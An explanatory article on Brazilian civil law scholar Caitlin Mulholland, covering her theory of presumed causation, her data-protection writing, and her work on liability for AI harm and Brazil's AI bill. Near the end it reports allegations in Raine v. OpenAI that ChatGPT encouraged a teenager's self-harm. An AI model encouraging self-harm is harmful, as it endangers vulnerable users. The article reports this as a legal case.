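# Caitlin Mulholland: a Brazilian civil lawyer's path from liability to data protection and artificial intelligence

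## Legal training and career at PUC-Rio

Caitlin Sampaio Mulholland is a Brazilian legal scholar who teaches at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio). Her original field is civil liability, the part of private law that governs when one person must compensate another for harm. She later took up data protection and artificial intelligence, and much of that work still concerns who must pay when something goes wrong and what the victim has to prove.

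In her author note to *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, an article on Brazil's AI bill in the *Revista Estudos Institucionais*, Mulholland (2026) describes herself as an associate professor in PUC-Rio's law department and says she has a doctorate in civil law from the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ). She coordinates Legalite, PUC-Rio's research group on law and new technologies, and holds a research productivity grant from CNPq, the federal research agency, which gives such grants to established researchers. The project number, 305493/2023-5, suggests she applied in 2023.

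In that note, Mulholland does not give the year of her doctorate, her thesis supervisor, her first degree or any master's. PUC-Rio's staff lists do not supply these details or the year she joined the university. An older undergraduate catalogue, PUC-Rio's *Direito*, lists her among the law teachers but gives no starting dates. Her connection with Legalite goes back to at least November 2018, when she referred her audience to the group's website in *Inteligência artificial e inclusão*, a set of slides on gender and AI (Mulholland, 2018).

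In March 2026 the law department advertised for student teaching assistants in 31 undergraduate courses. PUC-Rio's *Edital de Seleção* (2026) names Mulholland and Marcelo Calixto as the supervising professors for one of them, Civil Liability, which shows that she still teaches the basic law of damages to undergraduates while writing about chatbots. The assistant must have passed the course with a mark of at least 8 and works twelve hours a week to a plan that the supervising professor draws up. None of the 31 courses is about data or AI, but the list covers only courses in the assistants' scheme, so it is little evidence of what else she teaches.

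### A civil lawyer in a constitutional law programme

Mulholland is also a permanent professor in PUC-Rio's graduate programme in law, which mainly trains future professors and researchers. The master's began in 1972 and the doctorate in 1999, according to PUC-Rio's *Post-Graduate Program in Law of PUC Rio*, and sixteen of the seventeen permanent professors work exclusively for the university. CAPES, the education ministry agency that evaluates graduate courses, gave the programme a 6 in its latest four-year review, on a scale that PUC-Rio says runs from 3 to 7.

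The programme's overall field is "State Theory and Constitutional Law". Constitutional law traditionally governs the state, whereas Mulholland specialises in compensation, a part of private law, which governs dealings between individuals and companies (contracts, property, family, damages). Her connection to the programme is through her research line, "Legal Theory, Ethics, and the Construction of Subjectivity". Most of it is legal philosophy and the critique of individualism, with some psychoanalysis, but two of its five strands fit her work closely.

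The first of these is the reinterpretation of private law through the constitution, which Brazilian lawyers call the constitutionalisation of civil law. On the traditional view, a civil code is a more or less complete system meant to protect people's freedom to own things and make bargains. Brazil's 1988 constitution made human dignity one of the foundations of the republic. Scholars of this school apply such principles directly to relations between private parties, without requiring a statute to implement them. According to PUC-Rio's *Research lines*, autonomy of an "individualistic and patrimonial nature" then gives way to the full protection of human dignity.

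The change gives judges a different starting point in damages cases. Traditionally, a judge first asks whether the defendant did anything blameworthy. A judge who starts from the injured person's dignity asks whether there is a good reason to leave her without compensation, and the absence of carelessness may no longer be enough. This makes it easier to defend rules that compensate without fault or ease the victim's burden of proof. Mulholland uses the same vocabulary in 2026, writing that the law of damages has historically followed a "liberal-individualist" paradigm that attributes blameworthy conduct to an identified agent. She thinks this paradigm is poorly suited to harm from opaque systems that many parties build and run.

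The method does not determine how much new legislation Brazil needs, however. Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, two civil lawyers whom Mulholland quotes, also believe interpreters should look to the values of the legal order. They conclude that judges can usually answer new questions about AI with existing law, except where a new statute proves indispensable. Mulholland wants Congress to do more. To justify special rules on AI, she therefore needs to show what the existing rules fail to do, in addition to appealing to constitutional values.

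The other strand covers privacy, personal data and freedom of expression online, and the state's role in regulating and protecting these digital rights. It also covers how gender, race and class shape people's digital identities, a topic close to that of her 2018 slides. Nine professors share the research line, so its description is good evidence of what her colleagues work on but only weak evidence of her own opinions.

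Mulholland combined both strands in a seminar on AI and law that she organised at the university. PUC-Rio's *I International Seminar on Artificial Intelligence and Law* (2024) expressly links the event to her research line and reports 28 speakers, with an average of 70 people attending in person and 460 watching online. Topics ranged from correcting algorithmic bias to civil liability for damage caused by AI systems, and the stated aim was a public debate to prepare for regulation in Brazil. The university's accounts give different dates for the seminar. One gives 11 to 13 April 2024, while a technical report by PUC-Rio (2025) on what appears to be the same event gives 10 April 2025 as the first day. The technical report also lists Mulholland on the opening panel, which discussed Brazilian technology regulation from the 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil, to the AI bill.

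PUC-Rio also runs a professional master's in contemporary civil law and legal practice, where problems close to Mulholland's also come up. Lopes (2023) wrote a dissertation for that degree, *Teorias causais na responsabilidade ambiental*, on theories of causation in environmental liability. Calixto, Mulholland's colleague in the Civil Liability course, sat on the examining committee. He then supervised a study of AI liability, *A responsabilidade civil pelos danos causados por sistemas dotados de inteligência artificial*, which the university's repository published in October 2024. In it, Billwiller (2024) asks whether Brazilian law already has the tools to decide who pays when an algorithm treats a group of people unjustly. Mulholland and Tepedino disagree on this question, and Calixto was supervising work on it two years before Mulholland's 2026 article.

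### Harm, causal link and fault

Understanding the rest of her work requires some knowledge of liability law. A claim for compensation needs at least a harm and a causal link between that harm and the defendant's conduct or activity. Facchini Neto points out in *A ciência estatística e sua repercussão no nexo causal da responsabilidade civil* that this is true in every country, whatever its legal tradition; other elements may or may not be necessary. Fault, meaning wrongful or careless behaviour, is the most important of these other elements, and legal systems differ considerably over when to require it.

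If a pressure cooker bursts on the stove and burns the person cooking, the harm is easy to see. It includes the burns, medical bills, lost wages and pain, since Brazilian law compensates suffering as well as lost money. The causal link is between the manufacturer's product and those burns. If a pan of oil on the next burner caused them instead, the manufacturer owes nothing, even if its manufacturing is sloppy.

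Under fault liability, the cook has to show that the manufacturer acted wrongly or carelessly, for instance that it stopped testing its safety valves to save money. This is the basic rule of Brazil's Civil Code, Law 10.406 of 2002, which governs private relations in general. The opening words of article 927 require anyone who harms another by an unlawful act to repair the harm, and the Code's definition of an unlawful act includes negligence. If the cook, who is in hospital, cannot get the test records from the factory, she may well lose, even if the valve was bad and the company was careless.

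Presumed fault moves that burden to the manufacturer. The law assumes the manufacturer was careless unless it proves otherwise. It might bring to court its test records, the inspection reports and the engineer who signed them. If the judge is satisfied, the cook gets nothing, although her injuries are the same. The case still depends on how the company behaved, but a lack of evidence now counts against the company.

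Roughly speaking, Brazil's 1916 Civil Code made a dog's owner pay for a bite unless he could prove one of a few defences, such as having guarded the animal with proper care. The 2002 Code dropped that defence. To avoid paying, an owner must now show that the victim was at fault or that an overwhelming outside event was to blame.

That change made dog owners strictly liable, which means the victim does not have to show fault and disproving fault is no defense. The sole paragraph of article 927 of the Civil Code sets a general rule of strict liability. It covers cases that a statute specifies and any case in which the defendant's normal activity, by its nature, creates a risk to the rights of others. Congress did not list these activities, so judges have to decide which ones are risky enough, and a company with a new technology cannot be sure in advance whether it will be strictly liable.

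The injured cook would probably not need that paragraph, because the Consumer Protection Code (Law 8.078 of 1990) has a more specific rule. Article 12 makes manufacturers, producers, builders and importers liable for harm from defective products, regardless of fault. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect. The defect may be in the cooker's design or manufacture, or in poor information about its use and risks, such as a manual with no warning about blocked valves.

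Under Article 12, the manufacturer can still avoid strict liability if it proves that it never put the cooker on the market, that the cooker had no defect, or that the cook or a third person was solely to blame, for example because the cook wedged the valve shut. In consumer cases, the judge can also reverse the burden of proof if the consumer's story is plausible or she is badly placed to prove it. The company must then prove a disputed point that the victim would normally have to prove. This reversal concerns only evidence, so it can apply under strict liability and does not turn fault-based liability into strict liability.

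Liability still requires a causal link, and the central text on this is article 403 of the Civil Code, which limits compensation to losses that are a "direct and immediate" effect of the defendant's failure to perform an obligation. The article is among the rules on broken obligations, but Brazilian lawyers apply it to liability in general. Its purpose is to stop liability from extending indefinitely. The cook would not have been burned if the shop had been closed on the day she bought the cooker, or if a friend had not given her the recipe, but no one thinks the shopkeeper or the friend should pay. Treatment for the burns falls within the limit. If a drunk driver hits the ambulance on the way to hospital and her leg is broken, the manufacturer has a good argument that this injury falls outside the limit, because the driver is a nearer and independent cause.

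The case is harder when nobody can say what happened. Suppose the kitchen burned down, and investigators cannot tell whether the cooker burst and started the fire or a gas leak started the fire and destroyed the cooker. A presumption of fault and strict liability both relieve the cook of proving that the manufacturer was careless, but she still has to connect its product with her burns. Mulholland devoted a book to this difficulty in 2009, well before she wrote about AI, and in 2026 she still treats it as the victim's worst problem. Harm by an AI system raises several questions, including which harms deserve compensation and who should bear the cost, and she calls the proof of causation the most "dramatic" of them.

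## The 2009 book on presumed causation

The publisher GZ released Mulholland's book *A responsabilidade civil por presunção de causalidade* ("Civil liability by presumption of causation") in 2009, though other lawyers often date it to 2010. The book draws on her doctorate. In *Alternative causation, unidentifiable tortfeasors, and group liability*, Mulholland (2013) notes that the article resulted from her doctoral research and had partly appeared in chapter 3 of the book, but she does not say that the book is her thesis.

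Under article 373 of the Civil Procedure Code, claimants must prove the facts that entitle them to compensation, including the causal link. If the evidence leaves a judge unsure whether a factory's fumes made a neighbour ill, the factory wins. The present Code, enacted in 2015, lets judges reverse the burden of proof outside consumer cases too, when the claimant's task is impossible or excessively difficult. But if the factory doesn't know what happened either, reversing the burden only changes who loses, and the judge still needs a reason to rule against the factory.

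Judges have two classical theories of what counts as a cause. Under the equivalence of conditions, every event without which the harm would not have happened is a cause. Critics object that this makes the carpenter who built a bed responsible for the adultery committed in it. Brazilian lawyers rarely use the theory in damages cases, according to *A presunção do nexo causal* (2021), a survey of theories of presumed causation. Adequate causation is narrower. The judge looks back and asks whether an event of that kind would normally produce harm of that kind. Article 403's "direct and immediate" test is an alternative to both, and courts often mix the three.

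Both classical theories work best when somebody can reconstruct the chain of events. A judge has to know roughly how the neighbour fell ill to decide whether she would have done so without the fumes. Mulholland's book starts from a looser idea of cause. In a passage that Eugênio Facchini Neto quotes, she writes that causation is more a matter of probability than certainty, and that an event makes its effect significantly more likely without necessarily bringing it about. She can connect this idea to existing law through adequate causation, because judges already assess probabilities when they ask what normally follows from an event.

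### Harm by an unknown member of a group

In some cases, the only unknown is which of several people caused the harm. Lawyers call this alternative causation. The best-known Brazilian example is a 1970 decision of the appeal court of Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state. A parade float carried people dressed as hunters, who fired at pigeons thrown into the air. A pellet hit a spectator in the face and injured him seriously, and no one could tell whose gun it came from. Under the ordinary rule, he would have lost against each hunter, although one of them had certainly fired the shot. The court held everyone on the float liable.

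Mulholland accepts this result only if the victim has exhausted the available ways of identifying the culprit. The group's activity must also be dangerous, and its members must know that they belong to the group, which excludes a chance crowd. A member can escape liability by proving that he could not have caused the harm, for instance because the victim was shot and he carried no gun.

She finds a limited version of the same idea in article 938 of the Civil Code, which makes a building's occupants liable for things that fall or are thrown from it. When nobody knows which flat an object came from, courts have held the whole building liable. One older author would have exempted residents whose flats face the other way. Mulholland calls his view coherent in theory but impractical, since the victim would have to work out whom to sue. She prefers that the building pay and the residents divide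 the cost afterwards.

Brazilian courts have ruled both for and against group liability. In 1977 the Supreme Federal Court refused to hold a group of timber companies jointly liable for felling more trees than their contract allowed, because no one could show which of them had ordered the extra felling. In 2001 the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most questions of federal law, accepted group liability for a fatal fight between rival football supporters, holding that taking part in the fight was enough. In 1993 a haemophiliac who had contracted HIV lost his case against a hospital in Rio Grande do Sul because the infected blood might have come from elsewhere, and the court required him to sue every possible source.

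A Rio de Janeiro court was more generous in 2019. A woman had caught a bacterial infection around the time of operations at two hospitals, and the court's expert could not tell which hospital was the source. The trial judge dismissed her claim because a causal link had not been proven. According to *A presunção do nexo causal*, the appeal court reversed that judgment, relying on alternative causation and on the constitutional principles of dignity and solidarity.

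### The presumption and its grounds

The presumption of causation also covers cases with a single known defendant, where it is unclear whether the defendant's activity caused the harm. In her 2026 summary of the theory, Mulholland says the victim must prove that she suffered harm and that the defendant created a risk of that harm. The judge then presumes the causal link if the harm is typical of the risk. For example, a woman with a lung disease who lives near a factory would have to prove that she has the disease and that the factory released a dust known to cause it, but she would not have to trace the dust from the factory to her lungs.

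Mulholland intends the theory for strict liability and for mass harms. A nuclear disaster is an extreme example of a mass harm because its effects spread over a large area and many years and mix with other causes of illness. Direct proof must also be out of reach, but her readers differ on how strict this condition is. *A presunção do nexo causal* describes it as "objective impossibility", which a mere obstacle does not meet. Eugênio Facchini Neto, a civil law professor who was also an appeal judge in Rio Grande do Sul, reads the book as requiring only considerable difficulty. A great many victims of technical accidents could meet that standard.

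Mulholland's case for the presumption starts from the sharing of risks. She argues that someone who creates an unreasonable risk for others should bear the harm that typically results, even if no one can reconstruct what happened in the individual case. The causal link in law then becomes a probable connection between an activity and a risk, rather than a proven connection between an act and an injury. The civil lawyer Maria Celina Bodin de Moraes supports this change in her preface to the book. She argues that dangerous activities are inherently harmful, so a court can identify the harms typical of each and judge how likely the causal link is.

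Procedural law lets judges presume causation by using common experience, meaning what ordinarily happens, to infer an unknown fact from a known one. A judge who sees wet pavements at dawn can conclude that it rained in the night. But few judges have experience of how often a solvent causes leukaemia, and a judge who relies on intuition here may be siding with the more sympathetic party.

Mulholland therefore turns to statistical probability, which experts can calculate and the parties can check. She contrasts it with "logical" probability, which depends on how the individual judge interprets events. The court looks for similar cases and counts how often the effect follows the supposed cause. According to the account of the book in *A presunção do nexo causal*, the judge may presume the causal link when the probability exceeds 50%.

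### What a statistic proves

The following example is not Mulholland's. Suppose a disease strikes 10 in 100,000 people each year in the general population and 25 in 100,000 near a chemical plant. If 100,000 people live near the plant, 25 of them fall ill each year, 15 more than expected. These excess cases are 15/25, or 60%, of the total.

If the comparison is fair, this is good evidence that something near the plant is making people ill. But the neighbours may be older than the general population or smoke more, and small clusters of disease sometimes arise by chance. If experts rule out these explanations and the plant is the only plausible source, the court knows that the plant caused about 15 of the 25 cases.

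The judge does not know which 15 are the excess cases, because a patient whom the plant made ill may have exactly the same symptoms as one who would have fallen ill anyway. With no other information about a particular patient, the judge can estimate a roughly 60% chance that she is an excess case, but that figure comes entirely from her group. A family history of the disease might lower that estimate, and years of work inside the plant might raise it.

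Under the 50% rule this patient wins, and so do the other 24 if they sue and nothing distinguishes their cases. But in general, excess cases make up more than half of the total only if the local rate is more than double the ordinary one. Facchini Neto (2020), in *Julgando sob o signo da incerteza*, describes a scenario from the legal scholars Ariel Porat and Alex Stein in which a factory's radiation raises cancer in the area by 25%. For every 10 cases expected there would be 12.5, so the 2.5 excess cases would be only 20% of the total. On statistics alone every patient would lose, even though the factory had made some of them ill.

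### Objections and reception

The obvious objection is that defendants will pay for harm they did not cause. In the example, the plant compensates 25 people when it harmed about 15. The problem can be worse in alternative causation. Mulholland calculates that with two possible culprits, each has a 50% chance of being responsible, and with four the chance falls to 25%, so three people who did not cause the harm are liable along with the one who did. Hassen Aberkane, who wrote an early French study of the question, thought it fairer to hold a group of two liable than a group of twenty, where nineteen would be liable for someone else's act.

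Mulholland disagrees. She argues that group liability rests on the impossibility of identifying the culprit, whatever the group's size. The victim should receive compensation first, and the members can then claim against one another. She admits that they seldom do, because group members tend to protect one another. Still, a 25% chance for each member is well below the 50% that the statistical method requires. The two positions are compatible only because they deal with different kinds of uncertainty. The hunters' group certainly contained the person who fired, whereas the plant may have had nothing to do with a given patient's illness.

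Her broader reply is that a judge can reach a wrong result whichever way he decides. Facchini Neto illustrates this with numbers in an essay on tobacco. According to the medical research he relies on, smoking causes 80 to 90% of the cases of certain diseases, mainly of the lungs. If 100 patients sue separately and each must prove that smoking caused his own illness, all 100 may lose, although smoking did cause the illness of 80 to 90 of them. The court would then have avoided 10 to 20 unjust judgments against the company but issued at least 80 against patients.

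That argument is strong when the percentage is high and weaker near 50%, where the two kinds of error are almost equally common, so Mulholland needs the idea of risk creation to break the tie. The plant chose to expose its neighbours to a danger they did not choose, so it is fairer for the plant to bear the loss when the cause is uncertain. This is a reason to prefer one innocent party to another, but it does not show that the plant harmed the other ten patients.

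A court could avoid the overpayment by awarding damages in proportion to the probability. In the example, each patient would receive 60% of her loss, and the plant would pay about as much as 15 full awards, assuming similar losses. Facchini Neto reports that the English Court of Appeal moved towards proportional compensation in two cases in 2000 and 2001. But the 15 people the plant harmed would each go without 40% of their compensation. Proportional awards are therefore hard to fit into Mulholland's theory, which rests on the principle that victims should recover in full.

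Other Brazilian lawyers worry more about judges. Gustavo Tepedino had already warned in 2004 that ordering someone to pay when the elements of liability are missing makes that person "a new victim". Anderson Schreiber, another civil lawyer, criticises theories of causation that widen judges' discretion. *The presumption of causation in civil liability* accepts the presumption in principle but would limit it to cases listed in statute, so that judges could not impose liability on subjective grounds. Mulholland's reliance on statistics answers part of this concern, but *A presunção do nexo causal* points out that her method needs a large number of similar cases. A court may have none for a rare disease or a new product. Where a court does have enough cases, the article considers her approach closer to justice than the alternatives.

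Facchini Neto calls the book indispensable on the subject, but he takes the theory further than Mulholland would. In *A relativização do nexo de causalidade e a responsabilização da indústria* (2016), he applies it to cigarette makers, while acknowledging that she thinks they owe smokers nothing because smokers accept the risk.

Two years later, in December 2018, he applied similar reasoning as a judge when he wrote the lead opinion in a Rio Grande do Sul case over a smoker's death. The court presumed the causal link from the probability that smoking was the main cause, and ordered the manufacturer to pay according to its average share of the cigarette market during the years the man had smoked. Market-share liability comes from a 1980 California case about a pregnancy drug, in which the victim could not tell which company had made the pills her mother took. Mulholland's book sets out conditions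 for it, including that the makers' products are interchangeable and produce a typical symptom.

The Superior Court of Justice overturned the ruling in August 2020. It held that the cigarettes were not defective and that smoking is the consumer's free choice, which is close to Mulholland's reason for rejecting such claims. By contrast, a labour court in Rio Grande do Sul applied the presumption in March 2021. It presumed that a meatpacking worker had caught Covid-19 at his plant, because contagion there was very likely and the employer had not shown that it took the available precautions.

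## Data protection and the first work on artificial intelligence, 2018 to 2024

Brazil adopted its general data protection law, Law 13.709 (the LGPD), in August 2018. That November, Mulholland spoke about AI and gender at the Brazilian Internet Forum and submitted a long article on the new law to a journal. *Dados pessoais sensíveis e a tutela de direitos fundamentais* (Mulholland, 2018) examines how the LGPD protects information such as health records and political opinions. According to its author note, she completed her doctorate in 2006 and was an assistant professor who coordinated PUC-Rio's undergraduate law course.

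She does not appear to have explained in print why she turned to technology. Her earlier writing suggests that the change may have been gradual. In 2012 she commented on a Superior Court of Justice ruling about the "right not to know", which she derives from privacy. In that commentary she distinguished three meanings of privacy: being left alone, controlling where one's personal data go, and making personal life choices freely. The 2018 article adopts all three. It also cites her 2009 book, but for a point about dignity rather than causation. She argues that private law should consider people's actual circumstances and treat them differently where those circumstances require it.

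### Legalite and the 2018 talk

There is little public information about when Legalite began or who founded it. Kremer, a law professor who belongs to the group, lists it in her academic CV (Kremer, 2023) as a project running since 2018 with Mulholland as coordinator, but that may only be the year Kremer joined. Its members have included Maria Celina Bodin de Moraes, who wrote the preface to Mulholland's book, and Danilo Doneda, one of Brazil's leading data protection scholars. The group studies how new technologies, especially the internet, can violate constitutional rights. Its topics include AI, privacy within families, the right to be forgotten, the removal of online content, connected devices, online advertising and data protection.

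In her November 2018 talk, Mulholland gave the example of a job site that showed well-paid posts to women less often than to men. The early users who searched for those posts were mostly men. A system that learns from its users can treat that pattern as a sign of who wants the jobs and show them to more men, whose clicks reinforce the pattern. This can happen without anyone intending to exclude women. Her slides give no figures for this case, so it does not show how common such bias is. She also criticised giving voice assistants female voices, which she linked to a stereotype of women as helpful, subservient and unthreatening.

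Most of her remedies came from the Toronto Declaration, a 2018 statement in which human rights groups called on developers to look for discriminatory results in machine learning, prevent them and be open about what they have done. In practice, this means correcting bias in a model's design and training data, building diverse teams, and submitting systems that pose a serious risk to human rights to independent audits. For the job site, better data and audits would probably help more than diverse hiring, since a diverse team can still train a system on the clicks of mostly male users. All of these measures are meant to prevent harm, so they don't compensate a woman who has already missed a job because she never saw the advertisement.

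### Sensitive data and equality

The LGPD defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person. Sensitive data are a narrower group that covers racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinion, health, sex life, genetic and biometric data, and membership of a trade union or of a religious, philosophical or political organisation. Companies and public bodies need stronger grounds to use sensitive data.

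Mulholland opens her 2018 article with three cases. In 2016 the Australian Red Cross blood service exposed the records of 550,000 donors, including their answers about risky sexual behaviour. A Canadian company sold an app-connected vibrator that secretly collected data on how and when customers used it, and settled a class action for US$2.9 million. For the third case, China's social credit system, Mulholland relies on press reports that every citizen would have a single compulsory score by 2020, which did not happen.

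She finds that the blood service failed to keep its data secure, while the vibrator company broke the rule that data may be used only for a legitimate purpose explained in advance. She argues that the Chinese plan would also have broken that rule, and would have discriminated by deciding who could use public services.

That last point is why she ties sensitive data to equality as well as privacy. Equality concerns how others may treat a person because of a fact about her, and not only who may know it. Mulholland describes American insurers that used data on victims of domestic violence, which made the women appear ineligible for life, health and disability cover. The data came from public databases, so a right to secrecy would have come too late, and the women needed a rule against using the information to refuse them insurance.

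She also draws on Doneda to argue that data become dangerous through their use. Her chapter on liability, *Responsabilidade civil por danos causados pela violação de dados sensíveis* (Mulholland, 2021), adds the example of a University of Cambridge study of Facebook, in which researchers could infer users' race, sexual orientation and political leanings from the posts they had "liked". Thousands of likes can together amount to sensitive data, even though a single one reveals almost nothing. She therefore treats the LGPD's list of sensitive data as a set of examples and would apply the stricter rules to any processing that reveals such facts. This prevents a company from avoiding the rules by inferring a person's religion instead of asking for it. But it makes the rules less predictable, because a company may not know in advance what its data will reveal.

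Mulholland thinks some unequal treatment is legal. The LGPD forbids discrimination that is unlawful or abusive, and she accepts that a car insurer may offer mothers aged 35 to 45 a price based on their group's risks. She questions whether this reasoning can ever justify using sensitive data, and favours tight restrictions on its use.

Under the LGPD, consent to the use of sensitive data must be specific and separate from other terms. But the law allows some uses without consent, for instance when the government needs to share data to carry out a public policy. Mulholland criticises this exception because Congress decided in advance that the public interest outweighs a fundamental right. When she wrote in 2018, the constitution did not expressly mention data protection. She derived a right to it from the constitution's guarantees of privacy, confidential communications and access to information,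 and from habeas data, a court action for seeing and correcting one's own records. A constitutional amendment made data protection an express right in 2022.

### Liability under the LGPD

Under Article 42 of the LGPD, controllers and operators must compensate for any harm they cause by processing personal data in breach of data protection law. Controllers decide how to use the data, and operators process it for them. The harm can be financial or moral, and can affect one person or a group.

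The article also lets a judge reverse the burden of proof if the claim is plausible, if the claimant is badly placed to produce evidence, or if producing it would be excessively onerous. Suppose an insurer obtains a woman's medical history, which she had given to a clinic, a laboratory and a pharmacy. If she sues the clinic, the judge can order it to prove that the leak came from elsewhere. The clinic may have access logs that settle the question, but the patient cannot inspect them. Judges already had similar powers in consumer and other civil cases.

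Brazilian lawyers disagree over whether article 42 also requires fault. Gisela Sampaio da Cruz Guedes and Rose Meireles think it does, because the LGPD sets detailed standards of care and article 43 excuses a company that proves it did not break data protection law. Bodin de Moraes and João Quinelato de Queiroz describe a "proactive" form of liability centered on the duty to prevent harm and to be able to show that the precautions work. Doneda and Laura Schertel Mendes consider liability strict because processing personal data is inherently risky.

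Mulholland also favours strict liability. She argues that harm from data processing can affect an indefinite number of people and violates fundamental rights. She would apply the same regime to ordinary and sensitive data, since both can lead to discrimination.

If a hacker breaks into a clinic that had taken every reasonable precaution, the clinic owes nothing on Guedes and Meireles's reading. Mulholland would make it pay, because she regards break-ins and accidental leaks as risks that come with holding data.

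The text of the LGPD makes her position difficult to defend in this case. Article 44 makes companies liable for security breaches when they fail to adopt suitable protective measures, which sounds much like carelessness. One could reply that product liability is strict even though it requires a defect, and that a violation of the LGPD is equivalent to a defect. This argument works well when a company uses data for a forbidden purpose, which is illegal however careful the company was. It works less well for hacking, because a court can hardly decide whether the protective measures were suitable without asking whether the company took enough care.

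Mulholland also wants to relieve victims of proving harm. In her view, anyone who processes sensitive data outside the cases the law permits automatically harms the person whose data it is by violating her privacy, freedom or identity. The victim need not show that she lost money or a job. Mulholland compares this with the Superior Court of Justice's rule that people whose pictures are used commercially without permission do not have to prove a loss. The court has also presumed moral harm in some cases of wrongly exposed personal data. The presumption of harm is separate from the presumption of causation in her 2009 book, and a victim would still need to connect the unlawful processing with the company she is suing.

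In 2020 Mulholland also edited a book on the LGPD and wrote a chapter with Kremer on liability for data processing that violates equality, the problem her job-site example had raised. *Informativo LGPD*, a bulletin of the São Paulo state court (TJSP), lists an article by Mulholland and Mariana Palmeira on the legal grounds for using children's data.

### The book with Ana Frazão and development risk

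In 2019 Mulholland and Ana Frazão, a commercial lawyer at the University of Brasília, published *Inteligência Artificial e Direito*, a collection of essays on AI and law. A revised and expanded second edition has more than forty contributors, writing on subjects that range from competition and employment to the liability of company directors.

Mulholland and Isabella Frajhof, another member of Legalite, wrote the chapter on whether the LGPD gives people a right to an explanation of decisions made by machine learning. The LGPD lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing and ask about the criteria used. Critics had questioned whether European data protection law contained a right to an explanation, and Mulholland and Frajhof consider what those criticisms could mean for Brazil. The question also matters for liability, because a rejected loan applicant can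 hardly prove discrimination if she cannot find out why she was rejected.

Her other chapter is about harm from AI systems that make decisions without human involvement. She proposes that the companies that develop or exploit such systems should be liable on the basis of development risk, the risk that a product has a danger nobody could have discovered with the science available when the company released it. If a new sedative passed every available test and researchers found ten years later that it damages the nerves, the patients would get nothing under fault liability, because the manufacturer was not careless.

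Even under strict liability, lawyers disagree about who should bear this cost. European product liability rules have generally let a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that the danger was undiscoverable. Brazil's Consumer Protection Code does not list that defence but requires courts to consider when the product went on the market. Marcelo Calixto, Mulholland's colleague in the Civil Liability course, published a book on the question in 2004.

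An AI system that continues to learn can become dangerous after its release, whereas the sedative was dangerous from the start, even though nobody knew it. For example, a bank's loan system might treat applicants fairly at first but start rejecting people from a poor district after a year of new data. The bank could say that it had tested the system properly and could not have predicted this. Under Mulholland's approach, it could not avoid liability on that ground.

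She justifies this by social solidarity, a principle she takes from the constitution, which makes building a "free, just and solidary society" one of the republic's aims. Under this principle, one rejected applicant should not bear the whole loss caused by a technology that benefits many others. The bank can spread the cost of compensation through its prices or buy insurance. But solidarity alone does not explain why the bank should pay, since a public compensation fund would also spread the cost. The argument for charging the bank depends on the further point that it created the risk and profits from it. Liability also gives the bank a reason to keep checking the system after installing it, though it cannot make the bank avoid a danger that nobody could have foreseen.

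Mulholland is more hesitant about development risk in data protection. In her 2021 chapter, she notes that under article 44 of the LGPD, courts must consider the techniques available when the processing took place. She asks whether Congress meant this to excuse companies from liability for unknowable risks, and leaves the question open. If it did, a company could escape liability for an AI system's misuse of personal data by using the defence that she rejects in her AI chapter.

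Critics of Brazilian writing on AI liability have made two complaints that also bear on her proposal. One is that lawyers often design rules for science-fiction robots with human abilities and great autonomy instead of the systems people actually use, though this complaint has lost some force as AI agents have begun to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The other is that a single liability regime does not account for how much AI systems differ in complexity and risk. A film recommendation and a surgical robot both involve AI, but an unforeseen error by the robot can kill someone. Mulholland's chapter avoids part of this problem because it concerns fully automated decisions. Still, full automation is a poor measure of danger, since a film recommendation may involve no human while a surgeon supervises the robot.

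### Students and the 2024 seminar

Mulholland also supervised and examined research on these subjects. In 2021, Kremer completed a doctorate at PUC-Rio on autonomy, algorithms and racial bias, with Bodin de Moraes as her main supervisor and Mulholland as co-supervisor. She later led a Legalite project on reducing racial bias in Brazilian AI, which won a Google research award in 2022. Faria studied liability for unjust harm by AI systems in *A Responsabilidade Civil na Inteligência Artificial* (2022), written for a professional master's degree under Mulholland's supervision.

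At other universities, she sat on the committees for two master's dissertations on harm by AI. *Inteligência Artificial e Danos* (Affonso, 2019), written at UERJ, covers autonomy, risk and solidarity. *A proteção da vítima de danos causados por uma inteligência artificial* (Coutinho, 2022), written at the University of Brasília, approaches the subject from the victim's side. In the acknowledgements of a UERJ doctoral thesis that Mulholland examined, Teffé (2022) calls Mulholland's research on sensitive data and gender a reference.

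Other researchers could also present their work at the seminar Mulholland organised in April 2024. The organisers accepted 43 abstracts for four working groups, and PUC-Rio planned to publish the proceedings in two volumes. The university says the event led to partnerships and research networks with Meta, OpenAI, the law firm Pinheiro Neto, the Rio de Janeiro city attorney's office and Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, among others. Meta and OpenAI have a direct financial interest in how Brazil regulates AI and who pays for the harm it causes. PUC-Rio does not say that either company funded the seminar. It says a grant from PAEP, a public programme that supports academic events, paid for travel, venue hire and technical services.

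## Her criticism of Brazil's AI bill, 2025 and 2026

Since 2023, Brazil's Congress has been considering a general law on artificial intelligence, Bill 2338/2023. Mulholland thinks the bill's chapter on civil liability states the obvious, because it mostly tells judges to apply the Civil Code and the Consumer Protection Code, as they would anyway. She made this criticism in a 2025 book chapter and reused parts of it in her May 2026 article in the *Revista Estudos Institucionais*.

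In the article, Mulholland discloses that she used two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, as supervised research aids. She says she checked and reworked everything they produced. The journal lists 20 May 2026 as both the submission and acceptance date, which leaves little time for outside review.

### A chatbot and a voice

Mulholland starts from two lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's self-harm over months of conversation, and that the company put profit ahead of adequate safeguards. Their claims include strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, as well as negligence. OpenAI expressed sorrow and acknowledged that its protections can fail in long conversations.

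The case raises the question of whether a chatbot's output can cause a person's own act. Mulholland argues that the classical theories of causation aren't enough to settle this, because they assume a fixed chain of events and a chatbot picks its words partly at random. But a court would have more difficulty establishing what the boy would have done if he hadn't read the chatbot's messages, even though the written record shows what they said. That would be just as hard if a person had written them.

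In the other case, from Brazil, a professional voice actor sued the shopkeepers' association of a São Paulo shopping centre, alleging that an advertising campaign had used his voice without permission. The campaign's makers had used Microsoft Azure, and the trial judge thought proof that the voice was AI-generated was enough to clear the association. In October 2024 the São Paulo appeal court annulled the judgment and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. It reasoned that AI voice tools draw on recordings of real people who may never have consented, so using one doesn't release an advertiser from its duty of care.

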